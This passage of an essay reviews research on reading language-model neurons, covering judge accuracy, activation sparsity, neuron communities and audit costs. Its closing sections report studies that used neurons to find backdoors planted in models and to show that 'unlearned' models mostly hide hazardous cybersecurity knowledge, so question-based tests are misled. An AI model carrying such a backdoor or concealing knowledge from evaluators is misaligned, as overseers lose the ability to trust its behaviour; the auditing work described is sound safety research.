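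A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate it.

The simulation test is harder because the judge has to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers first measured how much damage removing the neuron did, then how much of that damage the simulated activations repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, measured only where the neuron is strongly active. If removing a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean that the simulation repaired about 58.

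The 73% score concerns the removal of one neuron, so it doesn't mean that the descriptions explain 73% of the model, or even 73% of a neuron's activations. Replacing thousands of neurons at once could be much harder, because errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next, as they did when Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every block of neurons in their model with transcoders.

In the third test, the judge used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons. It is weaker evidence about what the neurons do in ordinary use, because the images that most strongly activated InceptionV1's "cat" neuron contained whiskers that may have had little to do with the neuron's function.

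### Removing 92% of the activations

The descriptions mostly cover extreme activations, those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This would be a serious gap if the model relied on the other 94%. To test this, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token, leaving 320 of 4,096 in each layer. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

Most neurons contribute little at any one token, but the neurons that remain differ from token to token, so the result doesn't show that 92% of neurons are useless. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058, equivalent to choosing among 7.8 equally likely tokens instead of 7.4.

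However, an average can hide a large effect on a few tokens. The loss would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the right answer became 330 times less probable on the remaining one. If the weak activations matter mostly in rare situations, a test on ordinary text could easily miss their effect.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders. Their research organisation, Transluce, built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. When tested on matching verbs to their subjects, the method produced circuits about as small and as faithful as those made from autoencoder features. Readers who can get the same result from neurons don't have to trust a second network, the autoencoder.

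These results are compatible with superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Every layer shares the residual stream, so there is more pressure to compress what it carries. If the neurons also stored features in superposition, the features would interfere too much, and correcting the interference would probably take more resources than the compression saved. As further evidence, Linsefors notes that the method of Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer components in use in the neuron layers than there were neurons.

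The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries described the residual stream, so Anthropic may have needed an autoencoder there even if Sonnet's neurons are readable. But Linsefors mostly argues about what networks ought to do, and the count of components comes from one small model.

### Neurons that work in groups

Even a correctly labelled neuron may have little effect on its own. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

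For each of about 10 million prompts, the researchers estimated how much every neuron influenced the most likely next token, and kept the top five in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For example, if two neurons each appear in 1% of 10 million prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance, so 5,000 times would suggest a connection. A standard algorithm sorted the linked neurons into groups, which they call communities.

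One community promotes words that start with a vowel after *an*. The researchers tested six of its neurons, one in each of six layers that together have 86,016 neurons. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's top prediction is *essential*, but with the six removed it is *crucial*. Across thousands of prompts ending in *an*, removing the six changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept the six and removed all the other neurons in those layers, except four that are important on many kinds of text, the median divergence was only 0.053.

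Removing any one of the six did almost no damage. They seem to contribute to the same outcome, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

Other communities show a similar pattern:

| Function | Neurons | Text | Prediction | Without the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose *is* or *are* | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
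| Choose the ending of an ordinal | 21 | "Last updated date: 22" | nd | th |
| Copy a name from earlier text | 7 | A passage that mentions the file Delta.exe | Delta | location |
| Multiply | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

Some of Llama's arithmetic resembles that of the network that learned modular addition. Shilov and colleagues report that Feucht and colleagues had earlier found 28 neurons in one layer that add numbers, including in questions about months and hours. These neurons fall into groups by the period of the waves they use.

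The communities explain only a small part of the model so far. On new prompts, they could reproduce the contribution of at least one of Llama's 32 layers 10.3% of the time, at least four layers 8.7% of the time, and at least twelve layers 3.3% of the time. The search may be partly why these rates are low, since it ignored the last two layers and allowed at most 128 neurons in a community. But some of the computation may also involve many neurons at once.

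### Up to 286,000 neurons for one token

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. Cammarata reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and said the companion paper would discuss them further, but that paper gives sparsity numbers only for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) therefore tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

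| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 39 hours for one token in the smallest model and about 794 hours, or 33 days without a break, in the largest.

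Even with a perfect label on every neuron, this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to follow everything a model does, but it matters less to someone with a narrower question. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons, and the same ones recur from token to token, so a person could read every label once in about five months and then use the labels as an index. Reading its 27 billion weights at one per second would take 856 years. The person would still have to work out which of the 286,000 neurons contribute to a particular answer, and in what combination.

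inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse by a broader count. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Once those neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all of the active neurons together would bring this down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

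Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. If a router sent an expert only computer code, even an unselective neuron would appear to respond only to code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same may not happen in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Nobody has published that check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B yet, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

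### Which text to test on

A forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), objects to testing these descriptions on ordinary text. People want to look inside models partly to explain and anticipate strange behaviour, so a description should work on strange inputs. The post suggests testing them on nonsense, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, rare tokens that make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model must infer from the prompt.

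It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it adds to what a person would learn from reading the prompt. Many neuron labels would have trouble meeting this standard. If the prompt mentions Denver, learning that a Colorado neuron fired adds very little. The bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model would meet the standard, because it let the researchers predict mistakes that nobody could have guessed from the text.

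The objection is sound for the 95% and the 2.9%, which are averages over text the researchers chose. It is weaker against text written to activate a neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus does, since that text is unusual by design. But it is unusual in a way the description already predicts, and the post is about surprises.

### Readable parts and a readable whole

Cammarata's essay attracted attention well outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Specialists were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Neel Nanda of Google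 DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models measures something different from Cammarata's 90%. Hilton is estimating how much of a model's inner workings anyone can explain, while Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles with a recognisable main job. Hilton works at ARC, which found neurons with recognisable jobs in its 432-weight network but could not use them to calculate how often the network is right.

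Links between neurons account for much of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. At one label per second, a person could read a label for every neuron in a little over five days, but reading one for every pair would take about 3,200 years. Most of those links probably don't matter on any given token, and finding the ones that do is a separate problem from labelling neurons.

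Small error rates also add up when an explanation depends on many neurons. If it depends on 20 neurons and each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. A wrong label does less harm when several neurons promote the same outcome, as with *an*, than when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

Chris Potts's complaint that the essay makes none of the underlying problems easier seems too strong after the November papers. If neurons work about as well as autoencoder features, researchers can skip training autoencoders, which is a large and uncertain step. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

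### What a person knows when an AI did the reading

No human has checked most of the plain-English neuron descriptions in Goodfire's collection. One model wrote them and a second tested them, and both may share blind spots. For example, if neither recognized John the Ripper as a "John", the second model could approve a description that misses what the neuron does.

The tests do limit how much anyone has to trust the agents. When the judge predicts that a neuron will fire, anyone with a copy of the model can run it to check the prediction. But no measurement can show whether a neuron has "one main job" until someone decides what counts as a main job.

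A person can also check a random sample of the descriptions. If about 95% of them are good, checking 456 is enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points. At ten minutes each, that would take 76 hours, almost regardless of whether the model has a hundred thousand neurons or a hundred million. But a sample this small would almost certainly miss a rare problem, such as a wrong description of the one neuron in a million that triggers some hidden behaviour.

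An auditor needs a clue about where to look for such a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, got one by comparing each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that a certain trigger sets off, and the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours.

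They also used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. This is a better result than DeepMind got from sparse autoencoders.

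In their last study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and inspecting the neurons helped show how. Someone who tested such a model only by asking it questions would see its scores fall and could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.
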